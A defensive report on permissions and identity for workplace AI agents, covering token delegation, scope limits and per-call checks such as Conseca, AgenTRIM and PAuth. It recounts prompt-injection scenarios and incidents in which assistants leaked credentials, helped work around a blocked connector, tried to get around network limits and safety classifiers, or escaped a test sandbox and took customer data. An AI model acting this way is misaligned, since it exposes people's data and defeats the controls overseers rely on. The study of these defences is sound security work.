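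### Cases involving workplace data

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on an employee's work email, chats and files. In 2025, EchoLeak showed that an attacker could target Copilot without any action by the employee. *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a bulletin from the IT services firm Capstone Technologies Group, classes EchoLeak as a zero-click attack for this reason. EchoLeak is better evidence of a weakness in a widely used office product than of actual data loss by a company.

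A July 2026 case at OpenAI, described in Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, provides firmer evidence of access. Researchers at Hacktron found a flaw in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum. They used Claude to write code that exploited the flaw to obtain forum users' sign-in tokens. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through one employee's ChatGPT account, they could read files in a private code repository and propose changes to it.

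The researchers said they stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data. Before that, they had proposed one change, to a documentation file, but nobody accepted it. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of the repository's metadata and code changes. A criminal with the same access might have taken far more.

In this case, the researchers took over the employee's account and asked ChatGPT for what they wanted, without having to trick a model into disobeying its user. The case therefore belongs with the ordinary software weaknesses in Li, Li and Li's fourth class. Least privilege is still relevant because a token for a discussion forum did not need to work on ChatGPT. OpenAI later narrowed the permissions on these tokens.

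Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), a sponsored opinion article, describes two other recent breaches, at the software companies Vercel and Composio, that also began with a stolen OAuth token, the kind an app receives when a user lets it into an account. The attackers used it to get into Gmail and Google Drive. Such a token can keep working after a password reset, so resetting the password may not lock the intruder out. The article does not blame an employee's AI agent for either breach, but many agents rely on the same kind of token, and anyone who steals one gets whatever access it allows.

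### When no attacker is involved

Agents can also cause harm while trying to help. Li, Li and Li use the term "authority drift" for an agent that stretches its user's intent or carries on under uncertainty until the result is harmful. In the renewal task, the CRM record might lack last year's discount. The agent could stop and ask, or it could open other customers' records to estimate the discount. If it quoted another customer's price in the draft, the account manager might send it without noticing.

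An agent's behaviour can change while its tools, permissions and prompts stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent. After its upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. According to Clinton, the incident-response agent's reasoning logs show that it first recognised it had already done what was asked, then considered fixing the problem itself.

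Anthropic had assessed the agent's risks before deploying it. Its inputs were all internal, and the worst outcome the reviewers could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. After the upgrade, the worst outcome was a log line appearing in a proposed code change. The difference was small, but the original assessment had gone out of date without anyone changing a permission. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what they believe the current model can't do.

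An agent can do more serious harm by exposing credentials it comes across. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case observed by NordLayer, a security vendor, in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file that held the one access token it needed, along with production passwords and a token for an internal HR system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, the assistant collected all of the computer's environment variables, the settings that programs share, and exposed more passwords.

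In that case the assistant exposed credentials but is not reported to have used the extra ones to log in anywhere. The assistant in NordLayer's second case came closer to doing so. A connector blocked it from the company's internal documentation, so an employee, perhaps for convenience, asked whether a new token would provide another way in. The assistant went along with the workaround and confirmed that it worked.

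There is some evidence that models also try such things unprompted. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, each time to finish the user's task. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). A renewal email takes about six completions, so this rate would mean fewer than about one attempt per 1,700 such emails. That figure is only illustrative, because Anthropic's staff use the model for different work and monitoring counts only the attempts it catches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the newer model is much less likely to exceed its boundaries.

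An agent can cause a breach even when its operator means no harm. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a researcher was running security benchmarks with ARTEX, a program whose agents plan and carry out attacks, when an agent escaped its isolated test environment. The agent took customer data from an internal application used by the sales and marketing teams at WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers. WorkOS lost control of the data until the researcher deleted it. The company confirmed the breach and acknowledged that its own security failings had made it possible and that it had been slow to detect the agent's requests. Because ARTEX's agents are built to break into systems, this case is weak evidence of how often an office agent would do so.

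## Whose identity should the agent use?

The harm a misled agent can do depends partly on whose credentials it holds. When the agent requests the customer's record from the CRM, the CRM checks the permissions of the account those credentials belong to. The firm can let the agent use the account manager's own login, give it a separate account, or give it its own identity with authority she delegates for the task.

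According to Microsoft, teams consistently fail to decide which of these arrangements their agents use, and they discover the omission during an incident. The logs may record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role, so the investigation stalls.

| Arrangement | Access that follows | What the CRM's log shows | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | Everything she can do in the service | Her name only | The employee, at least while she is supervising |
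| The agent's own account | Whatever the firm gives that account, whoever sets the task | The agent's name, but often not the person it worked for | The account's owner, if the firm has named one |
| Authority delegated by the employee | At most what she and the agent are both allowed to do, if the service checks both | Both names, if the service records them | Whoever the firm's rules name, with a record of who delegated |

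Giving the agent the account manager's login takes no setup, which is probably why it is so common. If a contract date in the CRM turns out to be wrong, the log lists the change under her name, and the firm needs another record to find out whether the agent made it. The firm also can't cut off the agent's access to the CRM without cutting off hers.

A separate account solves both problems, and it suits work that is the same no matter who requests it. Clinton describes it as a self-contained service account with one purpose and no person attached. Anthropic uses such accounts for its incident-response agent and for Claude Tag, an agent that colleagues use by tagging it in Slack. Microsoft advises firms to give each agent account a named human owner and a written purpose. It also recommends keeping the account stable and making any extra permissions temporary, because creating a new identity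 for every task is impractical.

A separate account is less suitable for the renewal email. Suppose a firm has 20 account managers, each of whom can see only her own 50 customers. An agent account that serves all 20 managers needs access to 1,000 customers, so an instruction planted in one customer's email could expose the other 999. An agent using authority delegated by one account manager could reach at most her 50.

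### A separate account can still be a confused deputy

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that the agent can approve purchases and write to suppliers. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to accept whatever it produces.

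An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. These get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action, so detection takes longer.

The organisation in this scenario gave the agent its own identity and still ended up with a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. The log correctly shows that the agent made the payment, but not who prompted it. A separate identity makes an agent easier to recognise and switch off, but its permissions can still be far too broad.

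In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to delete the firewall logs as well. The agent complies because its own permissions allow this, although the insider is not in the IT group that should control such actions. Checking the requester's permissions as well as the agent's would have blocked the request. This check might also have helped in the procurement case, if each payment had required proof that an employee authorized to approve it had set the task.

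The agencies still recommend that developers make every agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. Firms should keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it.

### How delegation works, step by step

The main technical standard for delegated access is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020. It distinguishes between impersonation, where the service cannot tell the agent and the employee apart, and delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity while acting for her. OpenAI's August 2026 guide describes a similar exchange but does not prescribe a protocol. In the renewal task, a token exchange could work as follows.

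1. The account manager signs in through single sign-on and gives the agent the task. The firm's identity service now has a token that represents her.
2. The agent's runtime, meaning the running copy of the harness and its environment, proves its own identity to the identity service, for example with a certificate that the firm issued to it.
3. The identity service combines the two identities in a task token, which also states what the task is and what access it allows.
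4. The harness sends the task token back to the identity service and asks for access to the CRM. If the firm's policy allows this, the identity service returns a token that only the CRM will accept and that expires after a few minutes.
5. The harness presents the new token to the CRM. The CRM checks it, returns the customer's record and logs both names.

The harness repeats the exchange to get a different token for the mailbox. In the language of RFC 8693, the account manager is the subject and the agent is the actor. The decoded contents of the CRM token might look like this:

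```json
{
  "iss": "firm-identity-service",
  "sub": "account-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "renewal-agent" },
  "aud": "crm",
  "scope": "records.read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "task": "renewal-email-0412"
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the identity service vouches for by signing the token. The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, "sub" the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act", the actor claim, the agent itself. The "aud" claim identifies the audience, the only service that should accept the token. The issue and expiry times are 300 seconds apart, so the token lasts five minutes. The firm has added the "task" claim, which RFC 8693 does not define, so that an investigator can connect the request to the task. A CRM that doesn't recognise this claim would normally ignore it.

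If the agent passes part of the work to a helper agent, the helper becomes the current actor, and the first agent appears in a second actor claim nested inside the first. Under RFC 8693, services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main claims, and treat earlier actors as information. The nesting therefore helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't limit what the helper can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that authority should only shrink as it passes from one party to another. Under RFC 8693, whether it does depends on the rules the firm sets in its identity service.

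Even with delegation, an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request, as Surapani and colleagues point out. The account manager's name in the token proves that she started a task, not that she wanted everything the agent did during it. If a planted instruction makes the agent read a second customer's record, the CRM will still log the request under both her name and the agent's. The token's scope has to prevent this.

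Revoking the task token may leave the CRM token working, because exchanging a token under RFC 8693 doesn't tie the new token to the old one. OpenAI similarly warns that ending a task might not invalidate tokens that other services have already received. If tokens expire after five minutes, the firm may not need to revoke each one, though an agent can read a lot of records in that time.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

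OpenAI's guide says that agents must have their own identities and that firms must not treat these as interchangeable with employees' identities, even when an agent works closely with one person. Clinton is less strict and accepts that a personal agent such as Cowork may use an employee's own credentials. In his view, the person at the keyboard is accountable for the outcome, as she would be for anything else done with her login. He worries more about an agent that uses someone's delegated identity in systems that person is not watching, because it is then unclear who is accountable.

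OpenAI is mainly concerned with which program made a request and Clinton with who is accountable for it, so their positions are closer than they look. Clinton also wants firms to be able to tell an agent's actions from its user's. The harness can provide that evidence even if the CRM's log shows only the account manager, because Cowork can send the firm's monitoring system a record of each tool call with the user's identity. But if a malicious add-on copied the account manager's cookie and used it outside the harness, that record would not show it.

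They do disagree about whether an attentive employee is an adequate substitute for a separate identity. Clinton's rule depends on what the account manager is doing, which a login doesn't record. If she goes to lunch while the agent carries on, as Codex can on a locked Mac, she is no longer supervising it, although its credentials and permissions haven't changed. Even at her desk she may see only the finished draft, and it seems unfair to hold her responsible for an export she couldn't see. Letting the agent use her login is therefore defensible for a short task that she watches, but OpenAI's position is stronger for anything that runs unattended. OpenAI doesn't fully follow that position in its own products, since Codex often works through its user's logins.

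A delegated token does not settle Clinton's question either. It can prove that the account manager delegated the task, but the firm still has to decide whether she is responsible if the agent misreads it. OpenAI says that the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible, but this does not specify which of the two. It might be reasonable to hold the account manager responsible for the tasks she sets and the emails she sends, and the IT department for the access it gives the agent.

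### Licences, mailboxes and services that only recognise people

Separate identities can be expensive because vendors often charge for business software by the user. A firm with 200 employees and four services has 800 user accounts, and giving every employee's agent its own account would double that. One shared agent account per service would add only four, but each would need the combined access of everyone it works for. Microsoft warns that when several agents share a secret, the firm can't tell which of them acted and revocation is slow. Delegated tokens may avoid the extra cost, since the agent works for someone who already has a licence, but this depends on the vendor's contract.

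Email services have long let a second account access someone's mailbox, usually so that an assistant can help a manager. Microsoft's Exchange, for example, distinguishes "send as", where the recipient sees only the owner's name, from "send on behalf", where the recipient sees both names, much like the distinction between impersonation and delegation in RFC 8693. But mailbox delegation usually covers a folder or the whole mailbox, not a single thread, so an agent with its own account may still see password-reset links. The account manager could copy the thread into a folder that she shares with the agent and have it save its draft there. This is only a small nuisance for one renewal, but it won't work for an agent that has to find the relevant emails itself.

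Some services have no way to represent an agent. A CRM might accept the delegated token but log only the subject, so the log again shows only the account manager's name. The identity service's records would still show that the agent obtained a CRM token at 10:00, which helps unless she was using the CRM herself in the same five minutes. A service that accepts only a username and password can't use the token at all. The same is generally true when an agent clicks through web pages, because a browser's service session normally belongs to one user. In both cases, the firm has to choose between the account manager's login and an ordinary user account set up for the agent.

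These objections justify mixing arrangements, but not using the employee's login everywhere. Delegated tokens are the best choice where a service supports them. Where it doesn't, a separate account with few permissions is usually better than her login. The firm can let the agent use her login only for tasks she watches from start to finish. Each arrangement still needs limits on individual actions.

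### Standards for agent identity are unfinished

RFC 8693 is a finished standard, but it predates today's AI agents. It specifies how to exchange tokens, but not how an agent should prove what software it is running or how to turn a plain-English request into a scope. A newer proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman and colleagues, covers agents directly. In August 2026, OpenAI described it as an individual draft, not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

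The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has summarised responses to a consultation on agent security. OpenAI's guide cites both, but neither is a technical standard that a CRM vendor could implement. The Five Eyes agencies say that immature standards make agents riskier.

Deployments are not far ahead of the standards. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which an agent's actions can reliably be traced to a person, kept within what that person delegated, and challenged afterwards, all three together. A firm that buys a product with "agent identity" therefore can't assume that its CRM will recognise that identity. Clinton recommends asking vendors to show which controls work in the firm's own systems today. A simple test is to have the agent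 read one record and check which names appear in the CRM's log.

### Can a service refuse an agent that its user has authorised?

In the United States, a service can probably refuse such an agent through its terms of use, but the leading case, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, is unfinished. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's machine. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon wanted Comet to show when the Assistant was active by changing its user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself. This change would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Perplexity chose not to make it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

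Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, which had kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

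The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to decide whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but they never connect directly to Amazon's servers. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Smith was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

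The decision concerned only a temporary ban and the facts then before the court. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds or on different evidence. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, according to a footnote in the decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

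On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use that customers have accepted. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity a day later (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

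Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case has not reached a final judgment.

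For the account manager's firm, the contract with the CRM vendor probably matters more than hacking law. If the contract forbids automated access, her permission may not be enough, and the vendor might be able to suspend the firm's account. The dispute also shows a drawback of giving agents their own identities. The firm can supervise an agent more easily if it identifies itself, but services can also block it more easily, so companies that make agents have a reason to let them pass as their users.

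## How can permissions be limited to the task?

Whichever identity the agent uses, the firm can limit the agent's access in five ways: which services it connects to, which actions it can take in each, which records or recipients each action can involve, how much data it gets back, and how long the permission lasts. Microsoft advises combining several such limits, for example by site, data sensitivity and operation. Office products now handle the first two kinds of limit reasonably well, but the other three depend much more on the service that holds the data.

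### Services and actions

According to Anthropic, an owner of the firm's account can choose which groups get a Cowork connector after an administrator approves it and before employees authorise it for themselves. For example, the account managers' group could have the email and CRM connectors but not the HR one. Some connectors also let the owner choose between read-only and read-write access. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* describes only the administrator's approval and the employee's authorisation, and warns that enabling a connector gives it to everyone in the organisation. A firm that followed the guide when setting up Cowork may still be offering connectors to groups that don't need them.

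Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes an option to remove single actions from a connector, which applied to the whole organisation at launch. Clinton reports that administrators can now also apply it by role. He suggests removing the delete action altogether if the firm fears deletion most, because the agent will not attempt an action that is missing from its list of tools.

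Telling the model not to use an action is weaker than removing it from the list. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do, especially after a temporary failure. If the account manager's agent gets an error reading one record, it might try the bulk export instead.

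Most of these controls are set by job role, not by task. The account manager's agent has the same connectors whether she asks it to draft one renewal or to update fifty records. One exception is Cowork's default of requiring employees to approve a connector's write actions again for each task unless the firm allows lasting approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Read actions are exempt only if the connector labels them as read-only. Most custom connectors lack these labels, so Cowork requires approval for all their actions, including harmless ones.

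### What OAuth scopes can and cannot express

Under OAuth, the standard that most online services use for outside apps, the user approves a token's scopes when she connects the app to her account. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a scope normally covers an operator, such as "transfer money", whereas a task calls for an operation, an operator with particular values, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A token with the transfer scope also allows a transfer of $5,000 to someone else.

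Email scopes have the same gap. The usual permission to read mail cannot be limited to a single thread. It can also be hard to limit an agent to drafts. Gmail's scope for managing drafts also lets the app send them, while Microsoft's nearest equivalent excludes sending but includes deleting mail. A connector can leave out the send function, which stops the agent from sending through it. But if the connector's token still allows sending, anyone who steals the token can send email.

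RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an app request access to specific objects. A request for the renewal task might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "crm_record",
      "identifier": "customer-0412",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["contract", "contacts"]
    },
    {
      "type": "mail_thread",
      "identifier": "thread-7731",
      "actions": ["read", "create_draft"]
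    }
  ]
}
```

This only works if the CRM and the mail service have defined these types and enforce them. Sharma and colleagues also object that every value must be known when the user gives permission. Their example is a request to look up the balance at one bank and pay a quarter of that amount from an account at another. The amount isn't known until the first bank returns the balance. The objection matters little for the renewal email, because the account manager can pick the customer and the thread before the agent starts. It matters more if she asks for a draft to every customer whose contract ends this month, since that list comes from a CRM search the agent hasn't run yet.

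*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) offers some evidence that a service can enforce narrow tokens. The service in the paper compares each requested action and resource with those in the token before doing anything. One version also ties the token to a private key, so a thief needs both. This version passed all eight tests that the researchers had specified in advance, including a stolen token, a replayed request and an action outside the task. The tests show that the code works, but the researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources themselves, so the tests don't show that software can determine what a task needs.

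### How much data, and for how long

Even when an agent can read only one record, that record may contain more than the task requires. The agent needs the contract's price and end date from the customer's record, but not the internal note on discounts. If the connector returns only the contract fields and the contact's name, the note can't end up in the draft.

It is harder to limit what an agent accumulates over many calls. An agent that may read any of the account manager's customer records one at a time can read 50 records in 50 calls, and each call will pass its check. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on this kind of aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

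Time limits on an agent's permissions fail mostly because teams neglect to remove access. Microsoft describes a common pattern: a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the work seems to need only reading. Later the agent has to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access and never revisits the role. Extra permissions should therefore be temporary, but Microsoft warns that they become permanent in practice without an expiry mechanism.

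It isn't always clear when a task has ended, though. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and then to summarise it. The second request needs different permissions, and by then the agent may have read text written by an outsider. Starting again with an empty context is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. The account manager would face the same choice if she read the draft and then asked the agent to check last year's offer as well.

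Narrow permissions also require money and effort. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that they need systems for managing the tokens and can complicate workflows, and that a policy mistake can create a vulnerability or stop something from working.

### The renewal task, counted again

In the account manager's everyday browser, the agent had 16 service-action pairs and 12 disclosure routes. The table shows how these numbers fall as the firm adds each limit, assuming that she can see 50 customers and that the agent has no browser or command shell once the firm moves it to connectors.

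| Limit added | Pairs of service and action | Routes out without her approval | Customer data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyday browser) | 16 | 12 | 50 customers and the whole mailbox |
| Services: email and CRM only | 8 | 2 | 50 customers and the whole mailbox |
| Actions: read mail, create drafts, read the CRM | 3 | 0 | 50 customers and the whole mailbox |
| Records: one thread and one customer | 3 | 0 | One customer |
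| Fields and time: contract details, for this task | 3 | 0 | Part of one customer's record, briefly |

The first two limits account for the whole fall in both counts, and a firm can set them today in a product such as Cowork. But with only these limits, the agent can still read as much customer data as before. The record limit prevents an agent that can only create drafts from collecting the prices of 50 customers in a draft that the account manager might send.

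Limiting recipients also helps. If the agent can address drafts only to people already in the thread, a planted instruction cannot make it copy in a stranger. The criminal who has taken over the customer's mailbox is already in the thread, so this limit would not stop him, but he would receive at most data about the customer he is impersonating.

### Can a classifier predict what a task needs?

To set these limits for every task, a firm needs a quick way to turn a request such as "draft the renewal email" into a list of permissions. In September 2026, Noyan tested whether a small AI model could do this for his invented company, which has 15 permissions with risk weights that add up to 31. He used 600 synthetic workplace requests, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed. He trained the model on 500 and held back 100 for testing.

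Noyan's system grants a permission only if three layers allow it. The first is a fixed limit for each department. The second is a classifier that reads the request and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company. He compared the system's exposure with that of an agent that always holds all 15 permissions.

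| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

A sensible firm wouldn't give every agent all 15 permissions, so role limits are a fairer baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that role limits left. On its own, it left an average of 4.89 points of exposure per task, only 0.53 of which came from permissions the task didn't need. Most of the remaining exposure therefore came from access the agent needed, which it could still misuse if misled.

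The exposure figures also include wrongful denials. Noyan added up the weights of all the permissions the system withheld, whether or not the task needed them, and divided by 31. A system that refused everything would score 100%. Adding role limits to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, but the entire increase came from two tasks that each lost one permission they needed.

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. The classifier's rate was 21%. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%, but even the low end is above his limit. He also required an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten granted permissions should be needed. None of the settings he tried met both conditions.

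Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that he gave six examples instead of training. At the same setting, Haiku denied needed permissions in only 11% of tasks, but it granted 1.12 points of unneeded access per task, against 0.63 for the trained classifier. A firm can reduce one kind of error by changing the settings, but the other will increase. If 20 account managers each gave their agents ten tasks a day, a 23% denial rate would mean 46 tasks a day that failed or stopped to ask for more access. He suggests that a firm could instead let the classifier log what it would have denied without blocking anything.

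A better classifier might not help much, because the permissions are coarse. "Read the database" is a single permission whether the task needs one record or the whole table, and it made up a quarter of all unneeded grants. Noyan argues that splitting up such permissions would now help more than improving the model. Even a perfect version of his classifier would only choose services and actions, so it could narrow the account manager's agent's access as far as the third row of the renewal table, but not the fourth.

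### Poisoned task descriptions

The classifier reads the request before the agent opens any email, so an instruction planted in the customer's thread cannot widen the agent's permissions. This order does not help if the attacker's words are in the request itself.

Suppose the account manager pastes the customer's latest email into her request so that the agent doesn't need access to her mailbox, which is normally a good precaution. If the criminal has added a line to the email saying that the renewal also requires sending the customer list to an outside auditor, the request now describes a task that needs the database and external email. The classifier could correctly predict the permissions for that task and grant both, because it can't reliably tell which sentences are hers. The same could happen if another agent, itself misled, wrote the request. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier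 would grant too much in such cases. All 600 of his requests were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an attack would work.

The third layer doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so it should help when the classifier fails, but it would not help in this case. Noyan exempted the customer success department from the relevant rule because renewal proposals legitimately combine customer data with external email. Without the classifier, the rules reduced the role limits of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but customer success kept all of its 21 points.

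The rules also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments where they had an effect. A rule applied in advance removes one of two permissions whenever the role includes both, even if the task uses only one. Noyan says that checking what the agent does would avoid nearly all of these failures, but he did not test this.

### Checking each call

Three other systems, Conseca, AgenTRIM and PAuth, do check the agent's calls while it works. Conseca and PAuth write rules once for each task and then check every call against them. AgenTRIM changes the set of available tools from step to step.

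*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy based on the user's request and information the developers trust, such as folder names and email addresses. This model doesn't see the contents of emails. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's calls against the policy, so an instruction in an email can mislead the agent but can't change the check. In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows the agent to send email from the user's account to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. The condition on the subject is weak because a misled agent can type the word, but the limit on recipients is stronger.

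Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email. Averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do whatever her urgent emails asked. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary, and a test with one planted email is weak evidence of how Conseca would cope with a determined attacker.

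AgenTRIM, by Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, treats tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. At each step, the agent proposes the calls it wants to make, and the system responds in one of three ways:

- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent gets every low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed.
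- If the proposal is mixed, it gets the low-risk tools and must propose the others again later.

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, using only a short summary of the task's progress. That summary draws on what the tools return, so a planted instruction might still reach the second model. The account manager's agent would have only the draft tool when it is ready to write the draft, but while it is reading, it would have every reading tool, including one for the HR system if the firm had connected it. AgenTRIM's default settings therefore protect better against unwanted changes than against unwanted reading.

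Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated banking, chat, travel and office services. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions. They report that AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than any of the benchmark's four built-in defences, and that the agent completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than without it, whether or not there was an attack. The agent also completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than with four newer defences, but the researchers took the results for those defences from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

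One of AgentDojo's built-in defences has a model choose the necessary tools before the agent starts. Using 76 of AgentDojo's tasks, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) calculates that attacks succeeded against this defence 6.5% of the time, and that the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against the paper's own tool allowlist and 2.0% of the time against its full check of each call. The paper does not claim that its methods beat the built-in defence, because it tested them on recordings in which a blocked agent could not try another way. All the runs used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

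A list of allowed tools cannot stop an attack that uses the same tool as the task. If the account manager asks the agent to send an email, the list must allow sending, and a planted instruction can then make the agent email someone else. PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose as a replacement for OAuth scopes, is meant to prevent this by checking the values in each call.

1. The user submits a task, and each service involved receives a signed copy of the text.
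2. A model at each service translates the text into a short program, from which ordinary code derives the calls that the service should expect.
3. When a service returns a value, it signs it, so that the agent can't alter it.
4. The next service checks that each call matches its rules and that the values come from the right place. If they don't, it asks the user.

In the banking example, if the first bank reports a balance of $400, the second bank will accept a $100 payment to the first but block a $101 payment.

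Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. With their original wording, 71 of the tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 did not because they left out details. One, for example, asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include every detail, all 100 ran without a question.

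The 634 calls are a good test of the checking, but they don't test whether an attacker could corrupt the task description. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent fill in missing details before the user submits the task. If it takes those details from a poisoned email, the services will enforce the attacker's version of the task. PAuth relies on the user to review each task carefully, so it has much the same weakness as Noyan's classifier.

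For the renewal email, the mail service could require a particular thread and recipient, but it can't calculate in advance what the text should be. PAuth would probably have to check the text with the account manager, which is reasonable because she intends to read it anyway.

Translating a task with the model cost between $0.002 and $0.038, and each service has to pay for its own translation. A bigger obstacle is that the CRM vendor and the mail provider would both have to adopt PAuth. A firm could instead run a trusted proxy that holds ordinary OAuth tokens and applies the rules itself, but an attacker who took over the proxy could then do everything those tokens allow.

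### When the agent only clicks

All these systems depend on calls that specify an action and an object, such as the connector call `create_draft(thread-7731, text)`. An agent that operates the screen produces something like `click(812, 466)`, which could save the email or send it, depending on which button is at that point when the click arrives. The Enter key might start a new line in one chat app and post the message in another.

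An administrator can't remove "send" from such an agent, because its only tool is "click". Noyan's classifier could only grant or withhold control of the whole screen. AgenTRIM would have to label clicking as either low-risk, which would let a deletion through, or high-risk, which would send every click to the second model. With PAuth, the CRM would receive an ordinary request from a logged-in browser, without the task description or the signed values.

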